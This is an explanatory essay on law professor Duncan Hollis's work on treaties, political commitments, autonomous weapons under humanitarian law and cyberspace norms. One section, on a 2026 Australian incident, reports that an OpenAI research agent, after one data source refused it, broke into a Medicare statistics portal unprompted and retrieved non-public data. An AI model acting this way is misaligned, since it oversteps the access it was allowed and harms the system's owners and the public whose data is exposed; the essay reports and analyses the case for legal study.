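# Duncan B. Hollis on international law, AI and emerging technologies

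## Who is Duncan Hollis, and what kinds of international rule does he study?

Duncan B. Hollis is a professor of law at Temple University in Philadelphia. He works on public international law, the law that governs relations between states, and mostly on treaties and the rules for what states may do to each other through computer networks. Since 2015 he has also written a little about artificial intelligence. His work matters for AI because governments have so far responded to AI mainly with declarations, codes and principles, and rarely with treaties. Hollis has spent much of his career studying how these forms differ and how much the differences matter.

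Hollis came to the subject as a practitioner. According to the CV published by Temple University, he joined the legal office of the US State Department in 1998, worked in its treaty section from October 1999 to April 2003, and then worked in environmental affairs until June 2004. In the treaty section, he reviewed American agreements, guided them through the Senate and advised on what happens when someone breaks one. He was also one of the US negotiators of the Budapest Convention, an early treaty on cybercrime.

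He has taught at Temple since July 2004. He wrote regularly for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, from 2006 to 2018, and was a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, from 2017 to 2024. He and the lawyers Dapo Akande and Harold Koh convene the Oxford Process, a series of expert meetings and statements on how international law applies in cyberspace. He has also consulted for Microsoft's digital diplomacy programme since October 2017. Microsoft has co-sponsored at least one Oxford Process event and has an obvious interest in how states regulate technology.

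AI is a small part of Hollis's work. His CV lists 21 articles and 14 book chapters (a few still forthcoming), and one of each concerns AI. The chapter, *Setting the Stage* (2016), is about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A 2015 post on Opinio Juris covers some of the same ground. The article, *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), which he wrote with the law professor Ashley Deeks, is about whether lawyers can use text-generating AI to find and draft international law. He has recently been giving AI more time. In 2025 he presented the language-model paper in Chicago, Amsterdam and New Haven, and co-organised an Oxford Process meeting on the responsible military use of AI.

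Hollis's better-known work is about cyberspace and treaties rather than AI. His work on cyberspace includes *Why States Need an International Law for Information Operations* (2007), *An e-SOS for Cyberspace* (2011) and, with the political scientist Martha Finnemore, *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). His work on treaties includes *"Political" Commitments and the Constitution* (2009, with Joshua Newcomer), *The Oxford Guide to Treaties* (2012, second edition 2020) and *The Original Meaning of Treaties* (2025). Readers have to infer what these works imply for AI and defend that inference themselves.

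### Treaties, custom and promises

A treaty is an agreement between states, or other subjects of international law such as international organisations, that binds them under international law. Customary international law is unwritten. It arises only when states generally behave in a certain way (practice) and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*). Governments routinely send condolences when a foreign leader dies, but they do so out of courtesy, so no legal rule results. The ban on torture has both elements, so it binds even states that never joined a treaty against torture.

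A political commitment looks much like a treaty, but *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020) defines it as an agreement that is not legally binding and whose commitments are purely political or moral. Companies and universities can make such commitments too, since no legal rule limits who may do so.

Some scholars doubt that non-binding agreements exist. Jan Klabbers, who wrote a book on the concept of treaty, argues that states wishing to bind themselves can only do so legally. Hollis notes the objection but relies on state practice. States clearly believe they make non-binding agreements, and all eight governments in a Canadian survey said that such agreements were growing in number and importance. This doesn't refute Klabbers, whose point is about what states have done, whatever they believe, but it explains why foreign ministries still distinguish between binding and non-binding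 agreements.

"Soft law" is a looser term. In its narrow sense, it covers declarations, guidelines and commitments that shape conduct without being legally binding. Political commitments are one form of soft law in this sense, and being precise does not by itself make them law. Hollis warns against equating the two terms, because many writers also call a rule "soft" when it is formally law but is too vague to enforce, as a treaty article can be, or has no enforcement mechanism.

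A norm is broader than any of these. It is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, whether or not it is law. An actor that breaks one faces criticism or loses standing, but faces legal consequences only if the norm is also a legal rule.

The differences are clearest when someone breaks the rule. A state that violates a treaty in force commits an "internationally wrongful act". The injured state may then take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the earlier breach excuses if they are temporary, reversible and proportionate. If the breach is serious enough ("material" in treaty law), an affected party may also suspend or terminate the treaty. Violating a customary rule is also a wrongful act and can justify countermeasures, but there is no treaty to suspend or terminate. Treaties have established rules on interpretation, breach and termination,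 but lawyers still disagree about whether custom has any such rules.

Breaking a political commitment opens neither route, which leaves retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting off voluntary aid. Hollis gives the example of North Korea. When it reneged on a political commitment to suspend uranium enrichment, the United States stopped the aid it had promised in return and encouraged sanctions. He concludes that, countermeasures aside, the consequences of breaking a political commitment "may not differ too much" from those of breaking a treaty. One example isn't enough to support such a general claim, but it is a useful reminder that states can face consequences for breaking non-binding commitments.

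Political commitments can also gain legal force indirectly. The UN Security Council passed a resolution that made parts of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran binding, and Congress wrote the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds into American law. In 2011 a World Trade Organization panel used non-binding commitments on dolphin protection as the standard for judging whether the United States had complied with a trade treaty. The first two cases required a new political decision, but the panel needed only a standard to apply, so the states that made the dolphin commitments had less control over how others would use them.

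Scholars have long debated whether a state that relies on a non-binding promise can hold the other side to it. The tribunal in the Chagos arbitration between Mauritius and the United Kingdom concluded that a state's reliance on an expressly non-binding agreement cannot make it binding.

### The 2020 Guidelines

Hollis's fullest treatment of these distinctions is the Guidelines on Binding and Non-BindingAgreements, which the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, adopted in August 2020. Hollis sat on the committee from 2017 to 2020 and researched and drafted the text as its rapporteur for the project. He recounts in *IAJC Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements (with Commentaries)* that foreign ministry lawyers had asked for help because ministries, provinces and cities were signing more and more agreements whose legal status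 was uncertain. Thirteen governments answered his questionnaire. The guidelines are voluntary and do not try to settle points of law that states dispute.

The simplest advice is to write the answer into the text. A sentence stating that a document creates no rights or obligations under international law usually prevents the argument. Where the drafters left that out, the Guidelines list features that point one way or the other:

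| Feature | Suggests a treaty | Suggests a political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Title | treaty, convention, covenant, protocol | understanding, arrangement, declaration |
| Those who join | parties | participants |
| Verbs | shall, must, agree, undertake | should, seek, intend, promote |
| Clauses | entry into force, accession, denunciation | coming into effect, differences, modifications |

No single word determines whether an agreement is a treaty or a political commitment. A 1986 European document on military confidence-building said it would "come into force" on a set date, which sounds like a treaty, but the same sentence called its measures "politically binding". The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, although it uses "should" for a central provision on emission targets and "shall" for reporting. Hollis considers an agreement with some legally binding provisions a treaty,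 because a political commitment cannot contain any.

Governments and tribunals disagree about how to tell whether an agreement is a treaty. Some apply an intent test, under which an agreement is a treaty if its makers meant it to be one. Others apply an objective test, which relies on the text and its context, whatever the makers say they intended. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they diverged in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had not intended to make one. In the South China Sea arbitration, the tribunal found a declaration non-binding even though it contained treaty verbs such as "undertake", partly because China had repeatedly called it a "political document". Hollis thinks the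 court's approach to the Qatari minutes might have produced the opposite result there.

So two states can sign one text and sincerely disagree about what kind of agreement it is. The United States, for example, regarded certain defence memoranda with its close allies Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as treaties, while those allies regarded them as non-binding. The Guidelines tell each state to choose a test, announce it and stick to it, without assuming that others use the same one. If the two sides disagree while negotiating, a state should not sign until they have reconciled their views. If the disagreement surfaces later, they should weigh all the evidence together, share their conclusions, and consider clarifying, ending or replacing the agreement, with formal dispute settlement as an option.

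This is sensible advice for avoiding a dispute, but it gives no rule for deciding who is right if the dispute persists, because Hollis declines to rank the two tests. It also works best for governments that want clarity, and negotiators sometimes get a signature because each side can read the text its own way. The UN's International Law Commission has since taken up the problem. Its rapporteur, Forteau (2024), opened a study of the subject in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, and a second report proposes conclusions on how to distinguish such agreements from treaties.

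In *Delimiting “Agreements” for International Law* (2024), Hollis argues that lawyers debate whether an agreement is binding without first asking whether there is an agreement. He proposes that an agreement must have at least two participants (mutuality) and that they must share expectations about their future behaviour (commitment). A unilateral declaration fails the first requirement even if it is legally binding, and a summit "deliverable" that commits nobody to future conduct fails the second. Tacit agreements can meet both.

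The question became urgent in June 2026, when the United States and Iran concluded a memorandum of understanding to end what *Ceasefire Without End* (Stuster, 2026) describes as a 110-day war. On 23 June, Hollis published "Is the MOU a Treaty or Not and Why Should We Care?" in *Foreign Policy*. A survey of the legal debate by FDD (2026) quotes an analysis in which he calls the memorandum "poorly drafted", finds elements of both binding and non-binding agreements in it, and describes its status as "decidedly murky". The title "memorandum of understanding" doesn't settle the question, because only some states reserve it for non-binding texts.

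These distinctions matter partly because of domestic law. A 2015 American statute requires the president to send Congress "any agreement with Iran" on its nuclear programme, whether or not it is binding. In *Small Wars Journal*, Hollis and Orde Kittrie argued that the administration must comply with the statute or explain why it does not apply. The relevant question is the one from the 2024 essay, whether an agreement exists at all.

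### Two texts on AI

These categories can be applied to a statement on AI from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already adopted that position as policy, but Russia and China had not, and in 2023 China had reportedly been unwilling to commit to it. Deeks and Hollis read the 2024 statement as apparently a political commitment. Their caution is justified, because Hollis's commentary on the Guidelines says that an "agreed view" is not an agreement unless the participants also commit to changing or continuing their behaviour. "Affirming a need" could be an agreed view or an agreement. On the more generous reading, each president promised to continue keeping a human in charge.

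The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a useful comparison, though not one that Hollis makes. It has the marks of a treaty: it is called a convention, refers to "parties", and includes an entry-into-force clause and a right of denunciation on three months' notice. Meyer reports in *The first international treaty on AI governance* that ten states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had signed by December 2024, along with the European Union. The Convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, which Meyer expected early in 2025. On Hollis's definition it was already a treaty before then, because a treaty exists once states have concluded the text, but the duty to perform it begins only when it enters into force.

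If the United States or China let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, the other could protest, retaliate lawfully and stop cooperating, but the 2024 statement would give it no right to take countermeasures. A party that broke the Convention once it was in force would commit a wrongful act. Yet the Convention leaves much of its implementation to each government and, as Meyer points out, excludes both national defence and activities that protect national security interests. Nuclear launch systems therefore fall outside the Convention, and the 2024 statement, which does address them, is not legally binding.

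## Can the existing laws of war govern autonomous systems?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now they fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law of armed conflict. Its core rules require armed forces to aim attacks only at military targets (distinction), to call off attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to choose methods that spare civilians where they can (precautions). Governments wrote these rules for human soldiers and commanders. Hollis has no doubt that IHL applies to states that use autonomous weapons, but he doubts that lawyers can work out how it applies just by comparing them with older weapons.

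### The fog of technology

In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto and the American contractor Warren Weinstein. President Barack Obama admitted the mistake that April. Hollis wrote about the case in *The Fog of Technology and International Law* on Opinio Juris. Carl von Clausewitz had described the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders make decisions. Hollis uses "fog of technology" to mean the uncertainty that lawyers face when states deploy new or secret technology.

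Lawyers usually respond with what Hollis calls "law by analogy", applying the rules for an older technology with a similar nature or function. An armed drone resembles a piloted aircraft, so much of the law on air strikes carries over. The method weakens as a technology gains functions or effects that no earlier technology had, and Hollis thinks lawyers ought to struggle at that point.

Applying the existing laws also requires facts. The law professor Kenneth Anderson had listed three features that cyberweapons, drones and autonomous weapons share: they work at a distance, they can be very precise, and outsiders find it harder to establish who used them. Hollis considers this last problem, attribution, the most basic. Lawyers can say little about an operation if they don't know who carried it out, how the technology works or even that it exists.

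The American drone programme shows how slowly such facts can emerge. At first the United States refused to acknowledge the strikes, so outsiders could not tell which body of law applied or whether the government was applying any. As reports of deaths accumulated, officials began to defend the programme in general terms. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave the best-known defence in 2010. Lawyers could now argue about the legal framework, but the government still avoided discussing particular strikes. Obama's statement began a third stage. The government took responsibility for a specific strike and explained that, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, it had believed that no civilians were present and that capture was impossible.

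Obama's admission left the legal question open. When he took "full responsibility", he could have meant that the United States had committed an internationally wrongful act, or only that he felt morally answerable for a lawful one. One admission about two Western aid workers is also weak evidence of a trend, and Hollis warns that other governments, and Obama himself in later cases, might not repeat it.

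Information about how states use new technologies also comes from leaks such as Edward Snowden's, and from other states, which increasingly detect and publicise what their rivals are doing. In 2014, for example, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with cybercrime. Decisions and judgments also accumulate over time, until a technology no longer seems new. Hollis doesn't want lawyers to wait for that. He wants them to press governments to explain what they do with new technologies and why they consider it lawful, since nobody can judge whether the law is adequate without knowing how it applies today. He writes that autonomous weapons "may require entirely new frameworks", but he does not say what such a framework would contain, either there or in his later essay.

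### A duty to hack

His 2015 chapter "Re-Thinking the Boundaries of Law in Cyberspace: A Duty to Hack?" is about cyberspace rather than AI, but it contains his fullest criticism of analogy. In his summary for Opinio Juris' *Book Symposium* (2015), he questions the method's accuracy, effectiveness and completeness. Problems arise when a technology can do something that had no earlier equivalent, because lawyers then treat the new capability as automatically permitted or forbidden, which may conflict with the purpose of the law.

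Suppose an army wants to halt production at a factory that supplies the enemy's forces. It could bomb the factory or disable the machines for a month through a computer network. On the majority view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to an "attack", meaning an operation with violent consequences such as death, injury or physical damage. The hack would hurt nobody and cause no physical damage, so it isn't an attack, and planners have no duty to consider it when they choose how to attack. They may bomb the factory as long as bombing compares well with other violent methods.

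As a remedy, Hollis proposes changing the law to impose a duty to use cyber operations whenever they are the least harmful means available of achieving a military objective. The duty to take precautions would no longer depend on whether an operation counts as an attack. Planners would also have to count all physical harm, including harm to soldiers and military property, partly because civilians use many of the networks that armies may lawfully target. For example, a state with a lawful reason to disrupt Iran's nuclear enrichment plant would have to use Stuxnet, the malware that made centrifuges there spin until they broke, rather than an air strike that risked more harm. Hollis concedes that armies might spy on more networks under this duty to make sure that their tools would work.

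### An operation that damages nothing

Hollis (2016) extended this criticism to autonomous systems in *Setting the Stage*, an essay he wrote for a workshop at Temple that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) co-sponsored. He recounts in *Autonomous Legal Reasoning*, on Opinio Juris, that specialists on cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons tended to discuss their subjects separately, and that the workshop brought them together. In the essay he asks six questions: who should IHL regulate, what systems, where should the debate take place, when should the law apply, how should it regulate, and why? He took the list from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who used similar questions to evaluate human acts. Hollis says he is only setting the stage, and on most of the questions he identifies a neglected option and explains why it deserves study, but goes no further.

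Hollis's best example concerns when international humanitarian law (IHL) applies. In it, an autonomous system temporarily shuts down a factory or a stock exchange through its computers without breaking anything. The usual guide to such cases is the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of cyber warfare by an international group of experts, most of whom suggested that damage "requires replacement of physical components". On that view, the shutdown causes no damage, so it is not an attack. Hollis argues that the state would therefore not need to review the system's legality before deploying it, and that the principle of distinction would not prohibit targeting civilians. If the operation stood alone, it might not start an armed conflict, in which case IHL would not apply at all.

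The attack threshold therefore causes two problems. It lets an army ignore a harmless way of stopping a military factory, and it leaves civilians unprotected from operations that could ruin them without breaking anything. The duty to hack seems to address only the first problem, because it concerns the choice of means against lawful military objectives.

Lawyers still dispute the threshold, however. The experts behind the manual were divided, and Heather Harrison Dinniss, whom Hollis cites, argues that IHL is not limited in this way. Other international rules or national criminal law might also forbid the shutdown. The example depends little on autonomy, since a human hacker who closed the exchange would escape IHL for the same reason. Autonomy mostly makes the gap more serious, because software could run many such operations faster than lawyers could review them.

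The same concern prompts the "what" question. Malware could meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the US Defense Department excluded cyber systems from its 2012 policy on such weapons. Governments were also talking almost entirely about robots on land, at sea and in the air. Hollis thought leaving out cyber systems might be a mistake. Eric Messinger had argued that cyber operations were becoming so fast that banning autonomy in them would come close to banning cyberwarfare. Jason Healy had called Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon, although Paul Walker, another contributor to the workshop, considered it semi-autonomous at most.

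### Ban or adapt?

"When" can also have the more familiar meaning of whether states should regulate autonomous weapons now or wait. Human Rights Watch wants a ban. In two reports that Hollis cites, from 2012 and 2015, it argues that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage as circumstances change, and programmers cannot anticipate every situation. If that is right, testing each new weapon won't solve the problem, and states should act before their armies come to depend on the technology. Hollis complains that supporters of a ban call such judgments "uniquely human" without explaining why. This is a little unfair, since his own footnotes record the 2015 report's explanation.

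Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons and favour "gradual evolution and adaptation" of the existing law of armed conflict. They expect autonomy to arrive in small steps and think a ban would not work. Their approach also leaves room for weapons that improve on human soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. But gradual adaptation requires other states and lawyers to know how armies are using the weapons. Hollis's account of the drone programme suggests that they could argue for years without knowing the facts.

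Hollis doesn't choose between the two camps, but his "how" question helps explain their disagreement. IHL contains rules, standards and principles. A rule gives a definite answer once the facts are clear. For example, a soldier may not pretend to seek negotiations under a white flag and then kill the enemy. A standard, such as proportionality, requires someone to weigh many circumstances, often after the event. Principles, such as military necessity and humanity, only guide decisions. Hollis suggests that autonomous systems might follow rules more predictably than principles, that principles adapt better to new technology, and that third parties should judge whether a system has met a standard. The Human Rights Watch objection is strongest against machines that must apply standards. States could therefore permit autonomy for tasks that mostly involve rules and restrict it elsewhere, although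 Hollis leaves others to work out which tasks those are. He also points out that IHL empowers as well as prohibits, so lawyers should consider useful roles for autonomous systems, such as battlefield medical care.

Hollis gives three reasons why international humanitarian law should take account of autonomy. Autonomous systems may give armies an advantage, they may reduce suffering (for example, by distinguishing soldiers from civilians more reliably than people do), and they may be inevitable. He gives the last reason a lot of weight, arguing that bans did not work for the crossbow or the submarine, that the campaign against landmines remains incomplete, and that some armies still use chemical weapons. Although these examples show that bans are imperfect, they don't show that an imperfect ban is worse than none. Hollis concludes only that lawyers should keep thinking about other forms of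 regulation even if they favour a ban.

### Where states have taken the question

Few writers in 2016 were paying attention to the "where" question of which forum should address autonomous weapons. Campaigners preferred a treaty conference like the one that produced the landmines convention, while some states preferred to interpret IHL for themselves. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, was a middle option, and states were already discussing autonomy there. Hollis noted that the CCW had no exclusive claim to the subject and that another forum, such as the UN Human Rights Council, might produce different results.

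The choice of forum mattered a great deal because the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. In September 2026 its expert group still adopted a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the UN transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference*, the group's chair said that the agreed elements affirm that IHL applies, require human judgment and control, and cover accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Russia and Britain wanted the work to stay in the CCW.

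At the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on new rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported broad support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the proposal failed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the final night. The account is detailed but partisan, since Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

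States now have until 2028 to produce a text, which, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), could be legally binding or optional. An earlier draft that night had called for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Hollis holds that any legally binding provision makes an agreement a treaty, and on that view the draft would have committed states to working on a treaty, which the final wording does not do. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. For now, existing IHL remains the law, and states interpret it for themselves.

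The talks have not clearly answered Hollis's "what" question either. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the CCW's expert group, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. The group kept revising the text until September. Any definition that uses the word "weapon" also raises the old question of whether software that damages nothing is a weapon.

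### Could the law bind the machine?

Hollis's most unusual suggestion concerns who IHL binds. It binds states and individuals, and he asks whether it could also bind autonomous systems directly. Legal systems already treat companies as persons, and a company can be held responsible alongside its directors. Similarly, an autonomous system could have its own obligations without releasing the state that deployed it or the people who designed it. He argues that unpredictability strengthens the case, because rules for programmers alone may not be enough if no programmer can foresee everything a large program will do.

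Marco Sassòli, a specialist in IHL, rejects the idea. In remarks Hollis cites, he says that the rules of IHL "are addressed only to human beings". The duty to take all feasible precautions, in his view, covers what is feasible for the people using the machine, not for the machine itself, and only a human being can deliberately choose to disobey. This is a serious objection, because law works partly by giving people reasons to comply, and a weapon that fails to follow its instructions has malfunctioned rather than decided to disobey.

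The comparison with companies doesn't fully answer this objection. People run companies and can respond to a fine or a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Hollis admits that humans would have less control over autonomous systems and might one day have none, and that giving the systems duties would complicate the question of who is responsible for harm. By his own standards, the analogy is strained. He concludes only that researchers should compare the benefits and drawbacks, and accepts that truly autonomous systems might not yet be realistic enough to need such rules.

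*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents (systems that act on instructions with little supervision) that would obey the state deploying them except when an order would breach a designated treaty. The treaty would shape the agent's behaviour directly, but the agent would have no legal duties. The article rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive, and argues that the deploying state should be responsible for what they do.

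This avoids much of Sassòli's objection, since a machine can apply a rule without being its legal subject. Standards are still difficult, however. An agent may reliably refuse to enter a listed network, but a duty to avoid "excessive" civilian harm would require the kind of judgment that Human Rights Watch says machines cannot make. The article focuses on new treaties written for AI and mentions the laws of war as a possible extension.

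### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in June 2026 is a useful test of Hollis's "who" and "what" questions, although he has not applied them to it. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

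IHL did not apply because there was no armed conflict. Even in wartime, the *Tallinn Manual* majority would probably not have called the breach an attack, because it caused no physical damage. No one had built the agent as a weapon, but after one target resisted, it picked another and broke in without being told to. A definition that covers only weapons would exclude software like this, however much freedom it has to choose its targets.

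OpenAI is the obvious candidate to be held responsible. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for prosecution, while Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in the liability of companies that develop AI models. The United States would not normally be responsible for a private company acting on its own account. *Treaty-Following AI* deals only with agents that states deploy, so its proposal would not have covered this one. Giving the agent its own legal duty would have changed nothing unless OpenAI had built the agent to follow it, and a law could require that of companies directly.

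Attribution was easy only because OpenAI reported the breach itself. It found the breach in August while reviewing past agent runs, 54 days after the intrusion, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The company took another month to email the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. But the Australian government's main legal response is likely to be national, through an AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

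## What did Hollis learn from rules for cyberspace, and does it carry over to AI?

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the United States nor China would use hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty. Britain made a similar deal with China the next month, and in November the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same rule. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, return to this case repeatedly to explain how norms form and spread. Their article is about cyberspace, so whether its lessons hold for AI is a separate question.

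### How a norm forms

Finnemore and Hollis complain that governments and companies were treating norms as products, which they would negotiate, publish and expect others to follow. But publishing a norm's wording does not by itself make anyone share the expectation it describes.

On their account, a norm has four parts. Identity is the group the norm applies to, which in the espionage case was first two states, then three, then the G20. Behaviour is what members must do or avoid. Here they had to avoid hacking for commercial advantage, but the norm didn't cover ordinary spying on governments. Propriety is the basis on which the group calls conduct right or wrong, which can be law, religion, professional standards or, as here, a political promise. Collective expectation means that members actually share the belief. This was the doubtful part in 2015, because specialists disagreed about whether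 China meant what it had said.

Some norms grow out of habit. People at a week-long meeting tend to return to the seats they took on the first day, and by Friday everyone thinks of each seat as Jane's or Joe's. The United States worried that commercial hacking would become normal in the same way if nobody objected. Finnemore and Hollis read its 2014 charges against five Chinese army officers as an attempt to prevent that. China rejected the charges and pointed to leaked evidence of American spying on the Chinese company Huawei.

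Most norms that matter for regulation need someone to promote them, and promoters have three main tools:

- Incentives are rewards and threats. American officials let it be known that they might impose sanctions on Chinese officials involved in the hacking.
- Persuasion means giving reasons and framing the problem. The United States described commercial hacking as a threat to both its economy and its national security.
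- Socialization works through an actor's wish to belong to a group or keep its standing there. The United States publicly named China as an offender, and other governments later copied the agreement that two powerful states had made.

These tools can interfere with one another. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, because they now saw the fine as the price of a service. A state that complies only to avoid sanctions may likewise stop when the threat goes away.

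It is hard to tell which tool worked on China, or how well. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that the threat of sanctions may explain its agreement. By 2016 commercial hacking from China had reportedly declined, but the top American intelligence official still described Chinese cyber espionage as successful. In 2020, according to Kristen Eichensehr's review on Jotwell, American prosecutors charged hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing intellectual property. The norm gained formal support quickly, but its effect on behaviour is much less certain.

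Finnemore and Hollis think even an insincere promise can be useful. The Soviet Union signed the 1975 Helsinki Accords without meaning to honour the human rights provisions, but activists could then cite the text against it. Once China had made its promise, it had to choose between changing its behaviour and looking hypocritical. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since a broken promise can always count as an early stage of a norm the state will later accept. They do not claim to predict success, and they allow that failure may be the most common outcome.

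### Why the process matters as much as the text

Whenever actors apply a norm, they also interpret it, and each interpretation changes what others expect next time. Finnemore and Hollis therefore say that "the process is the product". Those who promote a norm can also lose control of it. The United States persuaded a UN expert group to accept that states are responsible for hackers who act on their behalf. Russia and China then pushed to shift the emphasis to accusers, who would have to make such allegations "responsibly".

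The choice of forum affects the result too. States have three broad options:

| Who takes part | Main attraction | Main risk | Example from cyberspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Quick and cheap to agree, and others may copy it | Outsiders may resent or ignore it | The 2015 deal between the United States and China |
| A like-minded group | Members can agree on more demanding norms | Rival groups adopt conflicting norms | Western-backed norms on free expression online against the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's limits on subversive speech |
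| All states | Covers everyone and avoids rival sets of norms | Slow, and often vague | UN expert groups on cybersecurity |

Promoters must also decide whether to use an existing institution. States placed export controls on hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an arms export control body with roots in the Cold War. This saved them from building a new institution, but security concerns then outweighed researchers' interests, and resistance grew, especially in the United States. A new forum doesn't inherit an older institution's priorities, but it takes time and money. One conference chair called 2014 "the year of infinite meetings", and small states can't attend them all.

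Choosing a legal form involves a similar trade-off. Treaties are more credible, partly because most governments need domestic approval to ratify them. Political commitments are faster to make, easier to change and open to companies. States can also keep them secret, but then outsiders can't learn the norm and adopt it. Secrecy is also a problem for customary law, because if the most skilled states hide what they do, lawyers will base customary rules on the visible practice of less skilled ones.

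### What gets in the way of the existing law

Most states now accept that existing international law applies in cyberspace, so the argument is about how. Hollis (2021), in *A Brief Primer on International Law and Cyberspace*, sorts the difficulties into five:

1. Silence. There are very few treaties on cyberspace, so lawyers depend on custom, which they can't identify while states keep their practice and legal views to themselves. Most states had said nothing.
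2. Existential disagreements. Some states deny that whole bodies of law apply online, including the law of armed conflict, the right of self-defence and the right to take countermeasures.
3. Interpretative questions. States may accept a rule and still disagree about what it means. They all recognise sovereignty, for example, but differ on whether a hack can violate it directly or whether it is only a principle behind other rules.
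4. Attribution. International law does not usually bind companies or individuals. A victim therefore has to find out who was responsible and, if the hackers were proxies, show that a state controlled them. The law has not settled how much control is enough.
5. Accountability. Governments that accuse others of hacking rarely say that the hackers broke international law, and the accusations have done little to change behaviour.

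Hollis and Finnemore had already examined the last difficulty in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020). Shaming works best where everyone accepts the norm. A government accused of torture denies the facts or says that what it did was not torture, but it does not defend torture. In cyberspace there is often no accepted norm. An accusation can still be what Finnemore and Hollis call an "opening bid", a proposal that states should treat this kind of conduct as wrong. Others may accept, narrow or reject the proposal, and a norm may result. If accusations persist and spread, states may eventually treat them as evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law forbids the conduct.

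The American charges of 2014 fit the first half of this account quite well, since an agreed norm followed sixteen months later. The second half is weaker. Hollis concedes in the primer that an accuser who doesn't mention international law may be implying that the conduct was lawful, if unwelcome. In her Jotwell review, Eichensehr adds that false accusations could distort the record from which lawyers infer custom. She wants a rule requiring governments to publish enough evidence for others to check.

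*State silence and the international law of cyberspace* (Sander and Hollis, 2025) examines how states' silence affects the making of law. Silence does not always mean consent. The UN's International Law Commission allows a failure to react to count as evidence of *opinio juris* only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Hollis's primer gives two reasons why silence in cyberspace will often fail that test. Some governments may be staying out of other people's disputes, and many lack the lawyers and technical staff to form a view. When a government is silent because it lacks that staff, its silence shows very little about what it thinks the law is.

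### The victim's side

In spring 2022, ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays) hit 27 Costa Rican government bodies and the country's health system. The government refused to pay and had to take tax, medical and social security systems offline. The following year, it ended its silence on international law in cyberspace by publishing a long statement of its views. Costa Rica was the 36th state to issue one, by Carpenter and Hollis's count in *A Victim's Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace*.

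Victims of cyber operations are likely to care more about lost function than physical damage, and Costa Rica's positions reflect this. It maintains that disabling a computer system, even temporarily and without physical damage, can be an "attack" under the law of armed conflict. On that view, the seemingly harmless shutdown of a stock exchange in Hollis's 2016 essay would be an attack if it happened in a war, and it would be prohibited because the exchange is a civilian target. Costa Rica also counts civilian data as a protected civilian object, which few if any states had done before, and says that some cyber espionage violates sovereignty. Several other states, including Canada, Germany and Israel, are more cautious about treating a loss of function as an attack.

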